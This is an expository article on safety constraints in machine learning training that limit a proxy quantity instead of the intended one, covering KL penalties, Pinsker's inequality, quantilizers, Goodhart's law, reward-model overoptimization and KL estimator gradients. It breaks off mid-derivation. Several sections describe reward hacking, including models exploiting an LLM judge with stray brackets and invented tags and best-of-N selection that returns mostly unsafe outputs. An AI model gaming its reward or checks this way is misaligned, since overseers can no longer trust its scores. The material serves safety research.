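# Safety constraints that bind on the wrong quantity in machine learning pipelines

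## What it means to limit the wrong quantity

Developers of machine learning systems may cap how far one training step can move a model, how far the finished model can end up from an earlier version, how much unsafe behavior it shows on average, or how high its outputs can score on a harm classifier. In optimization, each of these limits is called a constraint, and training searches for the best-scoring model among those that satisfy it.

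The capped number is usually a proxy for what the developer wants to control. For example, a developer who wants to reduce harm to people may cap a classifier's score because a computer can calculate it millions of times during training, while harm appears late and may never be measured. The limited quantity, Z, is the capped number. The target quantity, Q, is what the developer wants to hold down, such as harm or drift in behavior. The developer enforces Z ≤ z and expects this to keep Q ≤ q. A mismatch occurs when Z stays within z but Q exceeds q.

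A limit is binding when training would carry the system past z without it. A cap of 100 on a number that never exceeds 3 does nothing. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu et al., 2026) describes the trade-off that binding limits create for language models. Limits keep the output from degenerating, but stronger limits also keep the model from finding better solutions. The lost performance shows only that Z would otherwise have been larger, though a developer may take it as a sign that the limit is protecting something.

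### The claim behind the limit

Every limit on a quantity Z that is meant to control another quantity Q assumes that if Z ≤ z, then Q ≤ q, for every system that training could produce. Developers seldom write this assumption down, and it is hard to justify. Even if low Z has gone with low Q in every system built so far, a developer has little reason to expect the same of the next one, because training will select that system for its score from a far larger set than anyone has examined.

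*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four possible outcomes. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The developers cannot guarantee that the agent's ratings match people's, so they limit the share of outcomes on which the ratings differ to one in four. An agent that matches people's ratings of the first three outcomes but rates the crash 1.0 meets this limit, and it will crash the trains because it acts to bring about the outcome it rates highest.

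Cross and colleagues prove a general version. If people rate some outcomes above others but none as perfect, some agent could meet the limit and still drive human value to its minimum, unless the permitted share of disagreement is below one divided by the number of outcomes. Ten switches make 1,024 outcomes, so the share would have to be below 1/1,024, which permits no disagreement at all. The proof doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an agent, but its existence is enough to refute the claim behind the limit, which covered every system.

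The claim can also fail between training and use. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), a paper on limiting a model's loss on each training example separately, reports an experiment with the language model Llama-7b. Different training methods changed the spread of losses on the training examples but left the spread on test examples almost identical, so the developer controlled Z only on the data used to enforce it.

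### A cap on every step

Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates to a model, and the developer caps the length of each update, Z, at z = 0.01, in whatever unit measures the distance between two models. Q is the distance between the first model and the last, and every update is the full 0.01 long. If every second update reverses the one before, Q is 0. If all the updates point the same way, Q is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If they point in random directions, Q is typically about 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32. All three runs obey the cap, so it guarantees only that Q is at most 10.

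A developer who needs Q ≤ 1 can get it by lowering the step cap to 0.001, but that makes every step ten times smaller, including in runs whose steps would have cancelled out. The developer could instead measure the distance from the starting model and cap that.

Whether real steps cancel has to be measured. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. They saved copies of the model during training and fitted a straight line to the path of each weight, one of the model's adjustable numbers. In their main run, over 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, where 1 means a perfectly straight path. The log-probabilities of individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model produces one at a time, moved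 about as regularly. The pattern held in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

A random walk also has an R² well above zero, so R² alone cannot show that training moves in a consistent direction. Wang and colleagues found better evidence by extrapolating the lines from earlier steps. The resulting models performed about as well as models trained the whole way, which would not happen if training were a directionless walk. Single steps in this kind of training are noisy and partly cancel, but what remains accumulates roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

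### What optimization adds

A limit on the wrong quantity still allows at least one unsafe system. Optimization makes training more likely to produce that system, because it improves the score in any way the limit allows.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a content recommendation system whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. User attention is finite, so the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective because the other two are hard to measure. If optimization converges, diversity and well-being end up at their lowest possible values, because if either were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed attention to increase revenue, and score higher. With minimums of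 zero, an even split gives each of the four 5 units, for a total of 20. The system's optimum gives revenue and engagement about 7.1 each and the others nothing, for a total of about 14.1.

An optimiser can trade away anything that neither the score nor the limit covers. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that those other variables are likely to go to extremes when the objective forces its own variables to unusual values, but that this is less clear when ordinary values are enough.

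*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) simulates a system that draws N candidate outputs, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. Of all candidates, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass by mistake, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The safe candidates that pass have a true reward of 0.8, estimated with a typical error of 0.2. The unsafe ones that pass have a true reward of 0.2, but the typical error is 1.0, so a few of them get very high estimates. With one candidate, 2.3% of the returned outputs were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, 99.96% were unsafe and the average true reward had fallen from about 0.79 to 0.20, even though every returned output had passed the filter. Picking at random among the candidates that passed kept the unsafe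 share near its starting level, so the increase came from selecting for high estimated reward.

Limiting the wrong quantity is a form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and two of them matter most for limits. Regressional Goodhart occurs when measure and goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting for the measure also selects for error. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship holds in typical cases but breaks, often with little warning, in the unusual cases that strong optimization reaches. The severity depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to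 value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines whether further optimization is useless (the weak law) or harmful (the strong law).

### A bad objective and a bad limit

Most discussions of Goodhart's law concern a bad objective, where training raises a score but the score stops reflecting what people wanted. A bad limit is a different problem because the objective doesn't reward changing the limited quantity itself. Training raises the score until the limit binds, then satisfies the limit in whatever way lowers the score least, which may leave Q unchanged.

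Checking Q distinguishes a faulty objective from a failed limit. If Z and Q both stayed in range and the result is still bad, the objective is at fault. A chatbot can stay within a flawless limit on dangerous instructions and still flatter its users, because the people who rated its answers liked flattery. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where an agent can satisfy every safety limit and still exploit a misspecified reward. If Z stayed in range but Q did not, the limit failed, however good the objective was.

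The two faults can compound. In a second experiment, Wachi and colleagues drew up to 256 responses from a real language model for each of 714 adversarial prompts, ran them through a real safety filter, and used a reward model to choose among those that passed. With one reward model, the unsafe share of returned responses rose from 9.1% at one candidate to 13.4% at 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. The candidates and filter decisions were the same in both runs, so the reward model determined how often the filter's mistakes reached the output.

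Developers often add limits because they do not trust the objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives formal conditions under which a very capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective leads to catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, restricting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results. Limiting the right quantity therefore matters more when the objective is worse.

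### Where developers place limits

A large language model typically goes through five stages before it reaches users. In the first, data filtering, developers collect text, mostly from the web, and remove what they do not want the model to learn. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in the remaining text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples that show the wanted behavior.

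Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on scores instead of examples. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this training uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score is not an absolute measure of quality. Researchers call the language model being trained a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The policy produces an episode, which is one complete run such as a response, a conversation or a task. The reward model scores the episode, and an update makes high-scoring episodes more likely. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the premise is that raising this stand-in score will also raise the true score.

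To stop the policy from wandering off, developers compare it with a reference model, a fixed earlier model that is usually the result of fine-tuning. Training then maximizes

reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where KL is a measure of distance and β sets its price. This is a penalty and not a cap, but it works as a soft limit: a larger β keeps the policy closer. Zhao gives the purpose as keeping the policy near responses on which the reward model had training data and the language is known to be reasonable.

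Output filtering comes last, after deployment. A classifier checks each response and blocks some, or the system generates several responses and returns the best one that passes.

| Stage | Typical limited quantity | Target quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Classifier score of each document | What the model learns to do |
| Pretraining | Size of each update | Stability of the training run |
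| Fine-tuning | Loss on the chosen examples | Behavior on new prompts |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | KL divergence from the reference model; change in a token's probability per update; average cost, a score for unsafe behavior | Drift in behavior; reliability of the training signal; serious harm |
| Output filtering | Classifier score of each response | Harm that reaches people |

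The gaps between the second and third columns are of different kinds, and a fix that works for one row may have no effect on another.

### Measuring the distance between two models

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions. For a policy π and a reference model π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

with the sum running over every possible outcome y. In words, draw outcomes from the policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is under the policy than under the reference model, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper bound. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

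In this example, a model can only refuse a prompt or comply with it. The reference model π₀ refuses with probability 0.9 and the trained policy π with probability 0.5. Then KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats, while KL(π₀ ‖ π) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. Because KL divergence is not symmetric, a cap of 0.4 nats would forbid this change if it applied to KL(π ‖ π₀) but allow it if it applied to KL(π₀ ‖ π).

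Total variation is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. In the example it is 0.4, the drop in the probability of refusal. It is often closer to what a developer wants to know, because if total variation is at most 0.01, the probability of any event, including a harmful one, can rise by at most one percentage point.

The KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of the average KL divergences for its tokens, so 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens comes to 10 nats. These contributions are never negative, so they cannot cancel as the steps of a training run can.

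## How much behavior can change under a small KL penalty

A KL divergence of 10 nats over a 1,000-token response averages only 0.01 nats per token, but it allows a complete change in behavior. If the reference model gives some kind of response once in 22,000 attempts, a trained model within 10 nats of it can give that kind of response every time. Even about 0.08 nats can turn a one-in-a-million response into a one-in-a-hundred response.

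Developers still have a sound reason to use KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as limiting the consequences of errors in the reward model, which should be most accurate on text like its training data. The quantity developers want to limit is the damage from these errors, and often also drift in behaviors that the reward doesn't cover.

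### What the penalty allows

The policy that maximizes reward − β × KL gives each response a probability equal to the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model produces an exploit, a response that fools the reward model, once in a million attempts. Every other response earns a reward of 0. If the exploit earns 1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the best policy uses it in 2.2% of responses. If the exploit earns 2, the factor is e²⁰, about 485 million, and the best policy uses it in 99.8% of responses. The penalty doesn't cap the policy's distance from the reference model, because a high enough reward outweighs any β. Developers who want to control that distance often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target.

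Holding it there still leaves a lot open. Take any event that can happen in a response, such as the model giving instructions for a weapon. Let p be its probability under the reference model and q its probability under the trained model. The KL divergence between the two models then splits into four terms:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) + q × K₁ + (1−q) × K₂.

K₁ is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over responses in which the event happens, and K₂ is the same for the remaining responses. Neither can be negative, so raising the event from p to q costs at least

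q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

A policy can reach this minimum by multiplying the probability of every response with the event by q/p and that of every other response by (1−q)/(1−p). The relative frequencies within each group stay the same, so K₁ and K₂ are zero.

When an event's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the first term is 0.01 × ln(10,000) = 0.092 and the second is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) = −0.010, for a total of 0.082 nats. Making an event of probability p certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p), which is 10 nats when p is 0.000045. The table gives the minimum KL divergence in nats for other cases.

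| Final probability | From 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in a million | From 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.082 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 6.21 | 9.67 |
| 100% | 6.91 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

When the final probability is low, the starting probability has little effect on the KL divergence. Raising an event's probability to 1% from one in a billion requires less than twice the KL divergence of raising it from one in a million, because p enters the formula only through its logarithm, which is multiplied by q. KL divergence is therefore a weak limit on harms that are serious even when infrequent. In a service that answers a million prompts a day, a KL divergence of 0.082 nats is enough to raise an event's frequency from once to 10,000 times a day.

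A trained model can also lose a good behavior while its KL divergence from the reference model stays small. With q = 0, the formula reduces to ln(1/(1−p)). If the reference model adds a safety warning to 30% of its responses, a trained model can drop the warnings entirely with a KL divergence of 0.36 nats.

These are minimum values, and training may never find the policies that achieve them. The calculation also assumes that the penalty pushes the KL divergence down, but in some implementations it doesn't.

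### Pinsker's inequality

The mathematical case for KL divergence rests largely on Pinsker's inequality:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

Unlike a classifier or test suite, a small enough KL divergence limits how much the probability of any event can change, including harms that the developer never thought to list.

However, to guarantee that no event's probability changes by more than one percentage point, a developer must keep the KL divergence at or below 0.0002 nats for the whole response, or an average of 0.0000002 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. At 0.082 nats, the inequality permits a change of 20 percentage points. At 2 nats, it permits √(2/2) = 1, or 100 percentage points. No probability can change by more than that, so the inequality sets no limit at 2 nats or above.

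The event formula stays informative at larger KL divergences. At 2 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most about 18%. But to use the formula, a developer needs to know p, the event's probability under the reference model, which is difficult to estimate for a rare harm.

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use Pinsker's inequality to bound forgetting, the loss of older abilities during fine-tuning. They prove that for any test scored between 0 and 1, the average score changes by at most the average of √(2 × KL) over the test prompts. This bound is twice as large as necessary, since Pinsker's inequality gives √(KL/2) directly for such scores. At 0.5 nats, the published bound already reaches 1, the largest change possible on such a test.

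*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) uses the tighter version. Its method chooses fine-tuning examples that improve a target skill while keeping the estimated KL divergence on a reference set of prompts within a budget ρ. This limits the average rise in the probability of undesirable outputs to √(ρ/2), plus an error term for the size of the update. (The paper measures KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π₀), but Pinsker's inequality covers both because total variation is symmetric.) √(ρ/2) is about 0.2 percentage points in the coding experiment, where ρ was 0.00001, and 71 percentage points in the medical experiment, where ρ was 1. The first budget would give a meaningful safety guarantee if the approximations behind it held, but the second is too loose to rule out much.

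### Capping the probability ratio of whole responses

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit how much more likely any response can become, instead of limiting the KL divergence. A quantilizer ranks the responses the reference model might give by estimated reward and picks at random from the top share, such as the top 1%. With a 1% cutoff, no response can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference model.

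This does bound harm. If C(y) is the cost of response y and is never negative, then

Σ π(y) C(y) ≤ 100 × Σ π₀(y) C(y),

so the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the reference model. A one-in-a-million event stays at or below one in 10,000, however much reward it earns.

If no response is more than 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the KL divergence is at most ln(100) = 4.6 nats. But a KL divergence of 4.6 nats allows much larger ratios, enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 38%. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a very large ratio on a small share of responses adds little to it.

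The guarantee is weak if the reference model's expected harm is already high, because the quantilizer's could be 100 times as high. The cap also limits good responses as much as bad ones. If the reference model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will find it at most once in 10,000. A KL limit allows training to make that proof common, which helps explain why it appeals to developers who want the model to learn something new.

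### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues asked when a policy that maximizes a faulty reward under a KL penalty still gets better at what people want. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The answer depends on how common very large errors are, as with Goodhart's law in general.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Normal distributions have light tails, but financial returns have heavy ones, so a single extreme day can dominate a year. Kwa and colleagues' main theorem is that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

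The proof uses the event formula. Suppose a new policy raises the probability that the reward exceeds a threshold t from p to c/t, for some constant c. A share c/t of responses then has a reward above t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases.

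Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t. For t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, and the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases. If the reward instead exceeded t with probability e⁻ᵗ, which is not a heavy tail, raising that probability to 10/t would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats in each case.

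The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and for any distribution of texts there is a policy that produces it one token at a time. Kwa and colleagues also show that if V has a light tail, its average can't rise much when the KL divergence is close to zero. Together, the two results imply that the measured reward can grow without limit while the true value stays where it was. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Such a policy is hard to detect by reading samples, since nearly all of its responses look like the reference model's.

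A KL penalty works much better when the tails are light. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value under the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. A developer can then keep improving the model by relaxing the penalty.

That conclusion depends heavily on independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. They describe a case in which V follows a standard normal distribution and errors with a standard deviation of 2 affect only responses whose V lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and every tail is light. The very highest scores still go to mediocre responses with large errors, and selecting harder for the score can't raise V above 1.

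To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's on random tokens, where the result was ambiguous.

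They then ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one it found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The KL penalty worked well against this exploit because it was gibberish. The same 13.35 nats would be enough for a policy to always produce a fluent exploit that the reference model writes once in 600,000 attempts.

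These tests make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for the models examined, but they can't rule it out. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that ordinary training with a fixed β would settle on the near-zero-KL policies in their theorem. They are more worried about a cap on KL, where they expect training to reduce quality to make exploits more extreme. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the problem but can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to keep losses from growing past the limit.

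### The overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2023) provides the older experimental case for limiting KL divergence. It found that when a policy trained on an imperfect reward moves too far from its starting point, its true performance begins to fall.

This looks inconsistent with the light-tailed theorem, under which further optimization should keep helping. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true value were not independent, so optimizing for errors may also have selected for features that people dislike. They also suggest that the reward models in the 2023 study may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

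The curves are good evidence that large distances are risky, but weaker evidence that small distances are safe, because they show only the policies that particular optimization methods reached at each distance. The event formula covers every policy at a given distance, including those that a different reward or training method might produce.

### Where KL tracked behavior in 2026

Several experiments published in 2026 measured KL divergence or varied its penalty, and also tested behavior. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers turn a chat model into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It compares the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with three reasoning models of the same size. One was trained by reinforcement learning, one by fine-tuning on worked examples, and one by distillation,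 which trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs. All figures below are for neutral instructions.

| Measure | Chat model | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL on toxicity prompts (nats) | 0 | 346 | 357 | 474 |
| Toxicity score (out of 100) | 11.9 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 40.4 |
| KL on ethics prompts (nats) | 0 | 19 | 27 | 410 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
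| Stereotyped answers | 16% | 43% | 39% | 16% |

In each set of prompts, toxicity and ethics, the model with by far the largest KL divergence also behaved worst. The other two models had similar KL divergences and behaved similarly. This supports using KL divergence as a warning sign, but the comparison covers only three models, and Kini and colleagues present the analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

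The size of the divergence is hard to interpret. On toxicity prompts, a divergence of 346 nats accompanied a 12-point rise in the toxicity score, while on ethics prompts, 19 nats accompanied refusals of almost half of all harmless questions. Response length probably explains part of the gap, because KL divergence adds up over tokens, and the toxicity prompts call for about 150 words while the ethics prompts call for a one- or two-word verdict. The same cap in nats would allow very different amounts of change on the two sets of prompts.

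Stereotyping more than doubled in the models trained by reinforcement learning and by distillation, but stayed level in the fine-tuned model, which had the highest KL divergence on both sets of prompts where Kini and colleagues measured it. High KL divergence on those prompts therefore did not predict behavior on the stereotyping prompts. The result doesn't show that KL fails on the stereotyping prompts themselves, because they did not measure it there.

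All of these values are far above 2 nats, the point beyond which Pinsker's inequality gives no informative bound. Useful training routinely exceeds that threshold. Kini and colleagues put ordinary instruction tuning, the step that turns a pretrained model into a chat model, at 9 to 23 nats depending on the prompts.

Khan and colleagues compared methods of teaching models new tasks and found a steadier relationship across them, in which models that moved farther from the original in KL divergence forgot more. Standard fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 66.9 to 42.3. The score was 65.4 after their own method, which trains a model partly on answers sampled from its earlier checkpoints, and 66.7 after GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

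Their theorem doesn't explain this correlation, because it requires the KL divergence on the test prompts, whereas Khan and colleagues measured it on prompts from the new task and measured forgetting on other tests. The correlation is empirical and might not hold under a different kind of training. The damage was also uneven, as the same fine-tuning lowered the score on ARC-Challenge by 24.6 points but lowered the score on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, by only 3.7.

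### What a stronger penalty changed

A correlation between KL divergence and harm does not show whether limiting KL divergence would reduce harm. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, then tested 15 kinds of behavior, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery and willingness to accept shutdown. Plain fine-tuning changed the results by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

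Two of the models, each with 3 billion parameters, were fine-tuned with a KL penalty at different values of β. A result counts as shifted in the table if a statistical test placed the change beyond 5 points.

| β | Average change (points) | Shifted results, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, which is good evidence that the KL term affects behavior developers care about. Under that penalty, 13 results were still clearly shifted and another 53 were too uncertain to classify. Individual behaviors didn't always move back toward the original as β rose, and the penalty undid improvements as well as damage. Elcock and colleagues report β but not the KL divergence each model reached, so we can't tell from the experiment how much behavior changed at a given divergence.

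Jung and colleagues measured the drift their formula predicted, the actual KL divergence, and the change in test accuracy in 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models. As they varied the budget, predicted drift tracked actual KL divergence, with rank correlations of 0.97 in the medical experiment and 0.67 in an experiment on emotional support conversations. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose together.

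The link to test performance was much less stable. In the medical experiment, larger budgets tended to go with more damage on the reference tests, which covered social bias and common misconceptions (a correlation of 0.48). In the emotional support experiment, the correlation with damage was −0.74, so larger budgets tended to go with better results on the reference test, which covered school mathematics. KL divergence measures how much a model's outputs change, not whether the change is an improvement.

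Choosing medical training examples under the limit, rather than at random, reduced the drop on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.069 to 0.038, but it also reduced the gain in medical accuracy from 0.033 to 0.015. Most of the examples that taught medicine well also disturbed the reference behavior, so limiting the disturbance also limited the medical gain.

### Prompts that the average leaves out

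A KL penalty applies to the prompts in the training set, and the developer usually looks at its average over them. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a crime, and the reference model complies with such requests once in a million times. A trained model that always complies has a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats on those prompts, but this adds only 0.0014 nats to the average. If the training set contains no such prompts, the penalty places no direct limit on how the model responds to them.

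Training on some prompts affects behavior on others because the same weights produce every response. This may be why Khan and colleagues could predict forgetting on tests they had not used to measure KL. Jung and colleagues also found some carry-over. When they combined several reference sets but left out the social bias test, their method still kept the score on that test above the original model's. But they warn that a reference set that misses some behaviors may lead developers to underestimate drift.

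Better coverage of prompts would leave two other problems. Michael Cohen and colleagues have analyzed how a reference model that imitates people may be a poor guide in situations that people rarely faced. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues have shown that policies with similar actions can produce different outcomes.

### Penalizing steepness instead of distance

Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty where a program can check the answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples. For cases where the reward is less trustworthy, the paper proposes an alternative based on how steeply the reward changes around the current policy.

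The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the reward fastest, and its length measures how fast. Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared length from the objective, which steers training toward regions where the reward is flat. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the reward. If a small change in formatting makes a wrong answer score far higher, the reward is probably mistaken, because true quality seldom jumps so abruptly. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward. Neither assumption fits text well, so the evidence for language models is experimental.

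In one set of experiments, Qwen2.5 models were trained on school mathematics problems, and either a program or another language model judged their answers. The table shows the models' accuracy on test problems.

| Judge and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
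| Language model, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row is strong evidence for having some limit. Without one, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% as the model learned to exploit the judge. The smaller model's exploits included surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse. When the judge was a program, which left less to exploit, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points.

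Gradient regularization did better in all four rows. It also beat the KL penalty when Ackermann and colleagues trained models on general instructions with a learned reward model. With GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, the 3-billion-parameter model's responses beat reference responses 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization and 52.8% with the KL penalty. The extra computation was modest. In one setup, each model update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

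They also tested a compromise that keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference model with the current policy. On a summarization task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, although it brought no gain for one of the four models tested. Like a cap on every step, this method limits how far the policy moves between replacements but not how far it moves in total.

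Gradient regularization does not limit how far a model can move either. A model could lose its safety warnings or start refusing harmless questions while the reward around it stayed flat. These experiments measured accuracy and preference but not such side effects. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method could favor a region where the reward is flat but wrong. A low gradient would then mislead a developer who was watching it for signs of trouble.

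## KL penalties whose gradient does not reduce KL divergence

A KL penalty can constrain a model only if the weight updates it produces lower the KL divergence. Several common implementations correctly estimate KL(π ‖ π₀), multiply the estimate by β and add it to the training objective, but the resulting updates either have no average effect on this divergence or lower a different one.

Training code has to estimate the KL divergence because the exact value is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens. The code samples some responses from the policy and averages a formula over them.

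### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained how to get a low-noise estimate from samples. Researchers now call the three usual formulas K1, K2 and K3. For an outcome y sampled from the policy, let r = π₀(y)/π(y). Then

K1 = −ln r,
K2 = ½ (ln r)²,
K3 = r − 1 − ln r.

In the earlier example, the reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and the policy refuses with probability 0.5, so the true KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.511 nats.

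| Estimator | Value if the policy refuses | Value if it complies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| K2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 |
| K3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

K1 and K3 both equal the KL divergence on average, but K3 is never negative and varies about a quarter as much here, so it is a good choice for measuring KL divergence. For training, the formula must instead have the right gradient.

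### In the reward or in the loss

Developers put the KL estimate in either the reward or the loss, which is the number that training tries to lower. When the estimate is in the reward, the code subtracts β times the estimate from the response's score and treats the result as a fixed number. Training then makes the response more or less likely depending on that number. When the estimate is in the loss, the software differentiates it with respect to the weights. PPO, the older standard method for training on human feedback, usually has K1 in the reward. GRPO has K3 in the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and others describe.

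The average of an estimate K is Σ π(y) K(y). Changing the weights changes this average in two ways, because it alters how often the policy produces each y and also the value of K(y). By the product rule, with ′ for the rate of change,

slope of the average = Σ π′(y) K(y) + Σ π(y) K′(y).

Putting K in the reward gives the first sum, and putting it in the loss gives the second. Either one alone is usually wrong.

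### K1 in the loss

Let the vocabulary have two tokens, "refuse" and "comply", and let p be the policy's probability of complying. The reference model's is 0.1.

If the policy complies, K1 = ln(p/0.1), which has slope 1/p. If it refuses, K1 = ln((1−p)/0.9), which has slope −1/(1−p). The reference model's probabilities have dropped out of both slopes, since they only add a constant to each logarithm. Weighting each slope by how often its token occurs gives

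p × 1/p − (1−p) × 1/(1−p) = 1 − 1 = 0.

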